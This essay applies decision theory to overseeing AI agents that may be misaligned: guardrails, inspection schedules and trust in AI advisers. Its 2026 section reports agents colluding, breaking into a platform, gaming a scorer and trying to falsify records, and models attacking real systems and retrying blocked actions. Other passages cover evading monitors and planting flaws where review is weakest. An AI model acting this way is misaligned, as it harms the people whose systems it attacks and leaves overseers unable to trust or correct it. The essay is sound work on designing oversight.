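*Robust satisficing* uses a limit without needing one agreed prior. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe a decision maker who asks what would be good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Analysts at RAND, a US research institute, developed a related method for long-term policy. Computers simulate many possible futures, and planners look for policies that do reasonably well across them.

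Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, make the rule precise for sets of priors. They score each option by the share of priors under which its expected result is satisfactory. In the code-review example, suppose the overseer considers every chance of an adversary from 0% to 100% and accepts an expected loss of up to 30. Spot checks are then acceptable up to a 28% chance of an adversary, full review is acceptable up to 33%, and refusal is never acceptable, so full review scores highest. With a limit of 20, spot checks would score highest, and with a limit of 50, refusal would, because its loss is acceptable under every prior.

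Mogensen and Thorstad argue for robust satisficing on the grounds that rival rules use too few priors. A rule that uses only the most pessimistic prior, or only the most pessimistic and most optimistic, can reject a policy that does much better under all the moderate ones. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the priors to voters. Choosing the option that is *best* under the most priors resembles an election in which each voter picks one candidate, so similar options can split the vote. If 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies and 40% want only a tax, adding a second version of the combined policy could let the tax win. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so two slightly different versions of full review would not take votes from each other.

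To count the voters, though, the overseer needs a measure of each group's share of the priors. That measure looks like a probability distribution over priors, and averaging the priors with it would give the single prior that the overseer claimed not to have. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the measure isn't a probability if no prior in the set is the correct one. On this view, the right response to weak evidence is to have no exact probability at all. They aren't sure how convincing this reply is, since people who use these methods often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

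With the limit of 30, full review is acceptable under every prior that makes spot checks acceptable, and under some others, so it ranks higher however the overseer counts the priors. The method of counting would matter again if each scheme were acceptable under some priors where the other wasn't.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, apply Hurwicz's criterion to an AI system whose aims are unknown. In their medical example, treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does harm, and not treating has a payoff of 0. The designer knows what share of patients the treatment would help, but not which ones. An AI system could use other information, such as scans or genetic markers, to identify them. An aligned system maximises the designer's payoff, and a misaligned one minimises it.

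The designer has two ways to limit the AI:

- *Input restrictions* limit how much the AI's information can reveal. The designer sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability that treatment works, given whatever the AI sees about a patient.
- A *treatment rate* fixes the share of patients who get treatment. The AI chooses who they are. A hospital can check this share even if it can't check whether each choice was right.

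The designer commits to both before learning whether the AI is aligned or how the information relates to treatment success. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the information is as useful as the bounds allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the information is as useful as possible for doing harm. Each design therefore has a best-case and a worst-case payoff, and the *risk-reward frontier* consists of the pairs for which no other design raises one payoff without lowering the other. A designer who puts a Hurwicz weight *h* on the worst case chooses the point on the frontier with the highest weighted average of the two payoffs.

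For one group of patients and fixed bounds, the frontier is a straight line from *distrust* to *reliance*. Under distrust, the designer treats everyone or no one, whichever is better on average, so the AI has no influence. Under reliance, the designer sets the treatment rate that gives an aligned AI the most room to help. The designer moves along the line by changing the rate.

If the inputs are unrestricted, the line has a slope of −1, so raising the best-case payoff by one unit lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500, and the designer fixes the number of treatments at 400. An aligned AI with perfect information treats the 400 patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 400. A misaligned AI with the same information treats 400 of the other 500, for a payoff of −400. Treating 200 patients instead would halve both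 payoffs. Fixing the number of treatments still helps, since a misaligned AI could otherwise harm all 500, but it limits only the size of the possible gain and loss. If the worst case has more than half the weight, the designer should ignore the AI.

Fudenberg and Liang work through this case with a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. The success rate is 4/9, and so is the treatment rate. With unrestricted inputs, the score per patient is:

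(5/8) × (−4/9) + (3/8) × (4/9) = −1/9

Treating no one scores 0, so the designer is better off without the AI. But suppose the designer restricts the inputs so that the apparent probability of success can be as high as 1 but never lower than 1/3. The AI can then identify some patients whom the treatment would certainly help, but none whom it would certainly harm. Since everyone else has at least a 1/3 chance of success, the patients who are certain to benefit can make up at most 1/6 of the population. (1/6 plus 1/3 of the remaining 5/6 is 4/9.) The designer therefore sets the treatment rate at 1/6, or 150 of the 900 patients.

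An aligned AI now helps all 150. A misaligned AI chooses patients with the lowest permitted chance of success, so the treatment helps 50 of them and harms 100, for a payoff of −50. The score per patient is:

(5/8) × (−1/18) + (3/8) × (1/6) = 1/36

The designer has lowered the best case from 400 to 150 but improved the worst case from −400 to −50. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss, so using the AI is better than treating no one as long as the worst case has less than three quarters of the weight.

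The best restrictions are one-sided. When treatment is unlikely to help on average, the designer should let the AI see signs that treatment will work, but limit how clearly it can see that treatment will do harm. When treatment usually helps, the designer should do the opposite, because the AI is then useful for finding the few patients who should go without treatment.

Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups a cautious designer should stop delegating first. In their example, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle age group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer stops relying on the AI for the oldest group at a weight of about 0.56, by their formulas, then for the middle group at about 0.71 and the youngest at about 0.90. The groups whose success rates are furthest from one half, the point at which treating and not treating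 are equally good, go first. In the oldest group, no restriction can raise the lowest apparent chance of success above the average of 1/10, so a misaligned AI can always choose patients whom the treatment will probably harm.

For an overseer, the most useful result is that a quota on an AI system's decisions doesn't make the system safer relative to what it contributes, while a restriction on its information can. But the restriction works only if the designer really knows how much the inputs reveal. Fudenberg and Liang treat the bounds as something the designer can simply choose, and leave open how to derive them from actual data. A capable system might infer from permitted inputs what the designer meant to hide. The model also covers a single decision and allows only complete alignment or complete opposition, so the designer can't learn about the AI from early results. (Dworczak and Smolin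 use the same weighted objective in a model of AI advice.)

### A guardrail that looks for a cautious hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) combine probabilities and worst cases to check an AI system's actions one at a time. Before the system acts, a *guardrail* estimates the chance of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a limit, which works like a chance constraint on each action. However, the estimate depends on which theory of the world is right.

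One proposed guardrail can be explained by imagining a committee of wise people who each have a theory that fits the data, one of which is correct. Averaging their estimates of harm works if most members agree with the one who is right, but that member could be in the minority. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then block everything. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible given the data.

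The guardrail ranks theories by their posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

In the code-review example, the theories are that the agent is sound (90%), careless (9%) or adversarial (1%). Suppose the agent proposes a change whose chance of serious harm is 0.01% if it is sound, 0.5% if it is careless and 30% if it is adversarial. The average is about 0.35%, which is below the guardrail's limit of 1%, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the change. With α at 5%, the adversarial theory is too improbable to stay in the set, so the estimate is 0.5% and the guardrail still allows the change. With α at 0.5%, the adversarial theory stays in the set, so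 the estimate is 30% and the guardrail rejects the change.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. The proof requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero, and α to be smaller than δ times that prior. If the true theory is that the agent is adversarial, and it had a 1% prior, 95% confidence requires α below 0.05%. If the prior was one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million. With α that small, the guardrail has to take into account nearly every theory that the data haven't ruled out, which brings it close to Wald's rule.

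A simpler version applies to independent observations from a fixed source. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

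Bengio and colleagues tested both versions in a small simulated game. In each episode, an agent took up to 25 steps, choosing at each one among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the cautious guardrails with one that used the average estimate and one that was given the true chance of harm.

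With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, with sometimes more explosions and sometimes fewer. The simpler version was about as restrictive as the guardrail with a very low α, although the game didn't meet the simpler version's assumptions.

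The theorem is of little use in the middle of that range, because the game had 1,024 equally probable theories and the guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.001. At higher values, the guardrail still often overestimated harm, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

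Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the limit on each action's chance of harm was 10%, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. An overseer who approves actions one by one would have to set a lower limit when there will be more of them.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first problem to solve, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. Calculating the probabilities for realistic theories is also very hard, so in practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. A patient adversary is a particular problem for the overseer of a coding agent, because good behaviour doesn't make the theory that the agent is one less probable. A sufficiently cautious guardrail will therefore keep rejecting any change that an adversary could make dangerous,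 which is safe but could amount to not deploying the agent.

### Choosing the extra number

The usual objection to all these rules is that they replace one unknown number with another. An overseer who can't estimate the chance of an adversary may be no better at choosing a Hurwicz weight, the edges of a set of priors or a satisfactory level of loss. Halpern and Leung object in this way to a rival method that drops priors once they become too improbable, because its cutoff is a "somewhat arbitrary" parameter. They also object to sharp boundaries around sets of priors, because it is hard to see why 41% should be impossible if 40% is possible.

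One reply is that the pure criteria also require choices. Wald's rule is Hurwicz's rule with the weight on the worst case fixed at 1, and expected harm requires a full prior. Fixing the weight at an extreme avoids discussion of it but doesn't make it easier to justify.

An overseer may also not need a precise weight. Any Hurwicz weight between 0.25 and 0.77 leads to full review in the code-review example, so people who would choose 0.3 and 0.7 can agree on the scheme. Fudenberg and Liang calculate the whole frontier so that a designer can see the trade-off at each level of caution before choosing one. Knowing the thresholds doesn't resolve the disagreement between people whose weights fall on different sides of one, but it does identify what they disagree about.

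It may be possible to infer the weight on the worst case from simpler choices. Suppose an overseer faces a loss of either 0 or 100, has no idea how likely each is, and would accept a certain loss of up to 60 to avoid the gamble. Under Hurwicz's criterion, that implies a weight of 0.6, which the overseer can use for the harder decision. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), a reply to critics, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji defend the potential for calibrating attitudes to ambiguity in this way. The method assumes that people are equally cautious about an artificial gamble and a real deployment, which is doubtful when the deployment puts other people at risk.

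A rule can also do without a weight on the worst case. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, rank one option above another only if it is better in both the best and the worst case. If the chance of an adversary ranges from 1% to 10%, spot checks beat full review in both cases, with expected losses of 3.7 to 12.5 compared with 15.7 to 19.7. If the range is 1% to 40%, neither option ranks above the other, because spot checks are better in the best case and full review is better in the worst. The overseer may still have to choose, and Bardier and colleagues show that a natural way of completing the ranking brings back a weight on the worst case.

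The objection is strongest against numbers that no evidence could correct. A range of 1% to 40% is a claim about the agent, so a critic can ask why it isn't 1% to 10% and look for a test that would narrow it. But a Hurwicz weight of 0.6 expresses how much caution the overseer wants, and the people who would bear the losses may reasonably want a different amount. A deliberately wide set of priors combines the claim about the agent with the preference for caution, which makes both harder to challenge. An overseer could instead state the range of beliefs and the degree of caution separately, before calculating which scheme ranks best.

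## Whether the overseen system works against its overseer

A prior gives each state a probability that doesn't depend on which scheme the overseer picks. This suits ordinary bugs, because their location doesn't depend on which files the reviewer opens. But an adversarial agent that knows the review policy will put its flaw where the policy is weakest, so the chance of a flaw in a file depends on whether the reviewer plans to read it. People who defend averaging tend to have ordinary bugs in mind, while people who want worst-case guarantees tend to be thinking of adversarial agents.

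### The least favourable prior

A theorem from game theory connects the two criteria. Suppose the overseer may choose between schemes by lottery, and let *L*(δ, *s*) be the average loss of lottery δ in state *s*. For a finite table of losses, the *minimax theorem* says that:

min over lotteries δ of maxₛ *L*(δ, *s*) = max over priors π of minₐ Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*)

On the left, the overseer commits to a lottery, and an opponent who knows the lottery but not its result picks the worst state. On the right, the opponent commits to a prior, and the overseer picks the best scheme for that prior. Statisticians call the prior that achieves the maximum on the right the *least favourable prior*. It makes a good result hardest to obtain, as *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) explains. Every choice that is best by the worst-case criterion also has the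 lowest expected loss under this prior. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that in some problems the theorem fails or no such prior exists, but neither can happen with a finite table.

In the code-review example, refusing to deploy loses 50 in every state, so no prior can raise the expected loss of the best scheme above 50. The priors that justified refusal earlier, which make an adversarial agent at least 78% likely, all reach that limit, so they are all least favourable. Someone who objects to refusal can therefore say that 78% is too high and ask for the evidence, without having to argue about criteria.

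A defender of Wald's rule can reply that nobody believed the 78%. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives some support to this by pointing out that a least favourable prior depends on the criterion and on the options available. With the sandbox from earlier in place, for example, the only least favourable prior makes an adversarial agent certain, though nobody would conclude from installing a sandbox that the agent had become more likely to be adversarial. If the criterion is instead minimax regret, with the original losses and with lotteries allowed, the chance of an adversarial agent under the least favourable prior is only about 25%.

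The least favourable prior is more credible as a prediction of where an adversarial agent will plant a flaw than as an estimate of whether training produced such an agent, because the agent does choose where the flaw goes.

### One inspection for two tasks

Suppose an agent has done two tasks and the team has time to inspect one. A missed fault does 10 units of harm in the first task and 30 in the second, and an inspection always finds any fault in the task. The agent has planted exactly one fault, and it knows how the team decides what to inspect.

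| Inspection policy | Fault in first task | Fault in second task | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always the second | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The second 75% of the time, at random | 7.5 | 7.5 | **7.5** |

If the team always inspects the second, more valuable task, the agent will put a fault in the first, for a loss of 10. If the team instead inspects the second task with probability *p*, a fault in the first has an expected loss of 10*p* and a fault in the second has an expected loss of 30(1 − *p*). At *p* = 75%, both equal 7.5, so the agent can't cause a higher expected loss even if the team announces its policy.

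A Bayesian with a fixed prior gains nothing by randomising. If the fault is in the first task with probability *r*, inspecting the second has an expected loss of 10*r*, and inspecting the first, 30(1 − *r*). A lottery between them has an expected loss between the two, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. When *r* is 50%, always inspecting the second task has an expected loss of 5, while the random policy still has 7.5.

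The least favourable prior here is *r* = 75%. The agent usually chooses the less valuable task because the team inspects it less often. Under this prior both inspections have an expected loss of 7.5, so a Bayesian who predicts the agent correctly is indifferent between them and could still adopt the predictable policy of always inspecting the second task. A textbook theorem used in *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) helps to distinguish this policy from the random one: if a choice is best under some prior, and its average loss under that prior equals its largest loss, then it minimises the largest possible loss. The random policy meets this condition because both losses are 7.5, whereas always inspecting the second task does not because its largest loss is 10.

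The team also has to obey the draw. The draw will send the inspector to the less valuable task one time in four, and a manager may want to overrule it. If the agent learns that the manager always does so, the loss is 10 again. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proves that if a rule for re-deciding partway through is consistent with the original minimax plan, it must agree with updating the least favourable prior and minimising expected loss. The draw provides no information about where the fault is, so under the 75% prior both inspections still have an expected loss of 7.5, and the manager has no reason to interfere. The same reasoning applies to the earlier coin toss between two modules. Under a 50–50 prior, the audit still has an expected loss of 50 after the overseer has seen the coin, against 60 for scrapping the code.

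What would a Bayesian do who took the opponent seriously? They would stop using one prior for every scheme and ask how likely each state is *given* the scheme:

choose *a* to minimise Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) · *L*(*a*, *s*)

If they were sure the agent knew the policy and would exploit it, they would expect a loss of 10 from always inspecting the second task and 7.5 from the random policy, so they would randomise, as a follower of Wald's rule would. If they thought the fault was an ordinary one, equally likely to be in either task, they would always inspect the second.

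The overseer may well be unsure whether the fault comes from an agent that exploits the policy or is ordinary. Let λ be the chance of the first and 1 − λ the chance of the second. Always inspecting the second task then has an expected loss of 5(1 − λ) + 10λ, while the random policy has an expected loss of 7.5 in either case. The random policy is therefore better when λ exceeds one half. At least for this decision, the disagreement between the two criteria becomes a disagreement about λ.

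### An agent that watches the inspector

Arms control has the same problem. In an *inspection game*, an inspector checks whether someone is keeping to an obligation such as a treaty. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the standard assumption that any violation is strategic. Researchers have also applied these games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

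A patient opponent can wait until the inspector has no inspections left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can see each one happen. Suppose a team has one full review to use in ten weeks, and an agent intends to commit a single violation. The team loses 1 if the violation gets through and gains 1 if it catches it. By von Stengel's formula, the team should use its review in the first week with probability 1/11. If the review is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second week, and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth and certainty in the tenth.

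At the start, the review has a 1/11 chance of falling in each of the first nine weeks and a 2/11 chance of falling in the last. An agent that strikes immediately has a 10/11 chance of success and a 1/11 chance of being caught. An agent that waits for the review and strikes afterwards has a 9/11 chance of success and never risks being caught. With these payoffs, both plans are worth 9/11 to the agent, so it gains nothing by waiting. It still does well because there is only one review in ten weeks.

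The schedule depends only on how many weeks and reviews remain, not on how many violations the agent intends or what each is worth. The team can therefore follow it without knowing whether an earlier flaw got through, which overseers usually don't know. The result assumes, among other things, that an inspection always catches a violation happening at the time and that the penalty is proportional to what the agent would have gained.

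Announcing the schedule can help as well. Von Stengel shows that when a caught violation is bad for both sides, an inspector who can commit to the random schedule does better, because the other side then behaves legally as long as inspections remain. To see why, go back to the two tasks. Suppose the agent gains whatever the firm loses, counts discovery as a loss of 20, and may choose to plant nothing. If the team commits to inspecting the second task 65% of the time, the agent's expected gains are:

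- fault in the first task: 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5
- fault in the second task: 0.35 × 30 − 0.65 × 20 = −2.5

The agent does better by planting nothing, so the firm loses nothing to faults. Under the 75% policy, a fault in the first task would have been worth 2.5 to the agent. The best policy for deterring an opponent can therefore differ from the best one for limiting the damage. Tax inspectors can rely on people disliking fines, but it is much less clear what an AI system would treat as a penalty, or whether developers could know.

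### How far to follow an adviser that may be lying

Overseers increasingly depend on AI systems to tell them about other AI systems' work. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how someone should use advice of this kind. In their model, the adviser reports its information truthfully with a known probability α. Otherwise it is misaligned and can say anything. The person taking the advice chooses a rule for responding to it, and scores each rule by:

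α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (worst expected payoff if it is misaligned)

The formula averages over whether the adviser is misaligned and assumes the worst case only for what a misaligned adviser would do. This fits Shlegeris's distinction between bad odds and a real opponent.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule uses a *trust region*, a set of reports that the person takes at face value and combines with what they already know. Under this rule, the person treats any report outside the region as if it were the closest one inside it, with distance measured in a way that depends on what is at stake in the decision. If a reviewing system reports the chance that a code change is seriously flawed, the trust region is a range of percentages around the team's own starting estimate.

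Dworczak and Smolin solve one symmetric case exactly, and it gives a sense of the size of the region. Suppose the team starts at 50%, errors in both directions are equally costly, and a truthful reviewer's reports would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The region then extends on each side of 50% by:

(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / (2α)

| Chance that the reviewer is truthful | Reports taken at face value |
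|---|---|
| 50% or less | none |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 100% | all |

Even if the reviewer is 99% likely to be truthful, the team should treat "almost certainly fine" as an 8% chance of a serious flaw. This is more caution than 99% trust would suggest, because a truthful reviewer seldom makes such extreme reports. If the team acted on them fully, a misaligned reviewer would make one every time it wanted a bad change approved.

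With two possible states, advice is useless once α falls to one half, because a misaligned adviser can lie just often enough to make the advice uninformative. With more states the threshold can be much lower. Suppose a serious flaw is in one of ten modules, all equally likely, and the adviser knows which. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is truthful, auditing the module it names will find the flaw at least 20% of the time, whatever a misaligned adviser would say, compared with 10% for a module picked at random. In general the threshold lies between one half and one divided by the number of states, depending on what the adviser knows. More states don't always lower it, and Dworczak and Smolin give a symmetric example where it is one half for any number of states.

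The choices available also matter. If the team can only merge or reject a change, and has no information of its own, the best rule is nearly always to trust every report or none. Suppose that, averaged over all changes, merging the good ones gains 8 and merging the bad ones loses 2. Merging everything is then worth 6. Following the reviewer is worth 8 if it is truthful and −2 if it is misaligned, so the team should follow it only if it is more than 80% likely to be truthful. This threshold falls to one half only when the gains from good changes equal the losses from bad ones.

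Dworczak and Smolin also prove a version of the minimax theorem for this setting. When the possible reports and the person's own information are finite, the person could reach a best rule by predicting a particular strategy for the misaligned adviser and applying Bayes's rule, without binding themselves to it in advance. A committed Bayesian and a cautious overseer would then act alike, provided they agreed on α and on how a misaligned adviser would behave.

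The model takes α as given, though, and people disagree about its value. A long record of accurate reports is weak evidence for a high α, because a patient adversary could produce the same record. The person must also know how informative truthful reports would be, much as Fudenberg and Liang's designer must know what the inputs reveal. The adviser gives advice once and takes no action itself, and the person can't check the advice but makes the final decision. Dworczak and Smolin's cautious optimism about using AI in high-stakes settings depends on the person keeping that decision. Their practical example is a radiology system whose near-certain predictions count as strong evidence but require further tests or a second reader. The condition fails for an agent that writes and runs code, because it acts before anyone can discount its advice.

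### What agents did in 2026

Some evaluation designers assume that a system is trying to subvert its checks. Two investigations in 2026 provide evidence about what real systems were trying to do when things went wrong.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

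The agents' main aim seems to have been a good score. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 gave interest in the scorer as a reason, and it was the main reason for about 60. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but this rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a human.

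Unlike an ordinary bug, the agents responded to the oversight they expected. They believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so many spent days looking for ways to falsify those records. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, as METR understands it, and a simple cheat would have earned full marks.

METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but it saw only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from humans. The clearest cases were misleading descriptions attached to harmful files. METR cautions that it relied heavily on AI systems to search the records and couldn't rule out stronger examples. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

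In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on those statements. It found that the models had explained away good evidence that the targets were real, which it calls "biased reasoning", and had recklessly continued with their tasks when this could cause harm.

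Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The models differed in ways that matter for oversight. One stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most reruns from the same point it continued. Another identified its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission. The model that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5, hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence became clearer and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a few reruns with a safeguard that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried simple variations on the blocked action, while the other two models usually gave up the attack.

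Some of the evidence is harder to classify. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, the model was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm. Its stated reasoning would also have convinced one of Anthropic's monitors that nothing harmful was going on, even though Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. A model that reasons recklessly can evidently get past a check without planning to. Anthropic is judging its own models here, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

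### Neither careless nor adversarial

The July agents searched for weaknesses in a check, and Mythos 5 looked for ways around a block. They were trying to complete a task and treated the safeguards as obstacles. This makes them unlike the careless agent in the code-review table, which makes bugs at a steady rate whatever the reviewers do. They don't fit the adversarial column very well either, since nothing in either investigation suggests that they had long-term aims of their own or were trying to harm the people running them.

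This suggests adding a *reckless* state to the table, for an agent that works against a check only when the check blocks its task. Suppose the losses in that state are 60 for spot checks, 30 for full review and 50 for no deployment. Full review does fairly well because the agent makes little effort to hide from a human reader. If the chances of a careless and an adversarial agent stay at 9% and 1%, and some of the remaining 90% moves from sound to reckless, spot checks have the lowest expected loss until the chance of a reckless agent reaches about 28%. Above that, full review is better. The best choice is still no deployment under the worst-case criterion and full review under regret.

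That 28% is easier to estimate than the chance of a patient adversary, because reckless agents misbehave during tests. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour and thinks it unlikely in ordinary use. To estimate the rate for its own work, a team would have to test its agent on similar tasks, including some that the agent can't complete honestly.

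The incidents provide less evidence about the 1% figure for an adversarial agent. Open misbehaviour is some evidence against a hidden plan, because an agent with one would have reason to avoid attention. If an adversarial agent were half as likely as a merely reckless one to misbehave this openly, finding no concealment would halve the odds of an adversarial agent relative to a reckless one. That is a modest change, and the factor of a half is a guess about an agent nobody has observed. It also doesn't account for models that suspect they are being tested.

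The answer may also differ between parts of one scheme. An automated scorer or filter that agents can study for days faces something close to an opponent, whatever the agents think of the people behind it, so worst-case reasoning and random inspection are appropriate there. When a human reads the agent's work, the evidence so far fits recklessness better than a plan to deceive, so an estimate of expected harm is easier to defend. If a team replaces its human readers with automated checks to save time, worst-case reasoning becomes more appropriate, and the error rates measured under human review may no longer hold.

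## How far probabilities of rare failure can be trusted

An overseer who minimises expected harm needs probabilities, and often the ones that matter most are for failures nobody has seen yet. Estimates of these probabilities can be wrong because there are too few observations, the tests differ from real use, or none of the overseer's models allows for what is actually true. Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with the shortage of observations.

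### What a clean record rules out

In an earlier example, a team read ten thousand changes by one agent and found forty serious flaws. Suppose none of the forty was catastrophic. If every change has the same chance *p* of a catastrophic flaw, independently of the others, then *n* changes will all be free of one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, the team looks for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

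(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. With ten thousand changes, the limit is about 0.03%, so the record is consistent with about 300 catastrophic flaws in the agent's next million changes. The team would need about three million clean changes to lower the limit to one in a million.

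The rule assumes that reviewers recognise a catastrophic flaw when they read one. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

Rates above this 0.03% limit are still possible, so someone using Wald's rule can't treat it as the worst case. Someone minimising expected harm needs the average rate instead, which depends on the prior. If all rates from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible at the start, the average after ten thousand clean changes is about 0.01%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and the average is then about 0.005%. The clean record provides little help in choosing between these two priors.

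Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by starting them closer to the failure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested. By the rule of three, finding none in 300 trials would still be consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and finding none in 3,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.1%. AISI also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. An assessor could multiply such a figure by the chance that a model starts an attempt, but the unprompted trials give only an upper limit on that chance.

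### Extrapolating from near misses

A system that gives a safe answer may have come close to giving a harmful one, and researchers can use how close it came to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a language model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) on artificial prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to broader behaviours, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical.

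Jones and colleagues start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. They measure this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. Most of the risk in a deployment tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast those probabilities.

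The forecasting method converts each query's probability *p* of eliciting the failure to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and uses the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general conditions, the scores of the most extreme queries fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare the queries are, so extending the line gives a forecast for still rarer queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The score then rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in queries. Two more tenfold increases give a forecast of about 13% for the riskiest query in 100,000, although the test contained nothing above 1%.

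Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, using older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

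They also tried to predict how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test had made the model choose such an action, the forecast frequency was off by a factor of about eleven on average, compared with more than ten thousand for the simpler method.

Real deployments can involve billions of queries, so a forecast from a thousand would have to extend the line about a thousand times further than Jones and colleagues could check. They also drew the later test queries from the same source as the earlier ones and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. The method would probably fail for an agent with a backdoor. Such an agent might have almost no chance of misbehaving until it saw the trigger and then misbehave every time, so ordinary queries would include no near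 misses.

### Tests that the system recognises

Many models now notice when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a rise in this awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

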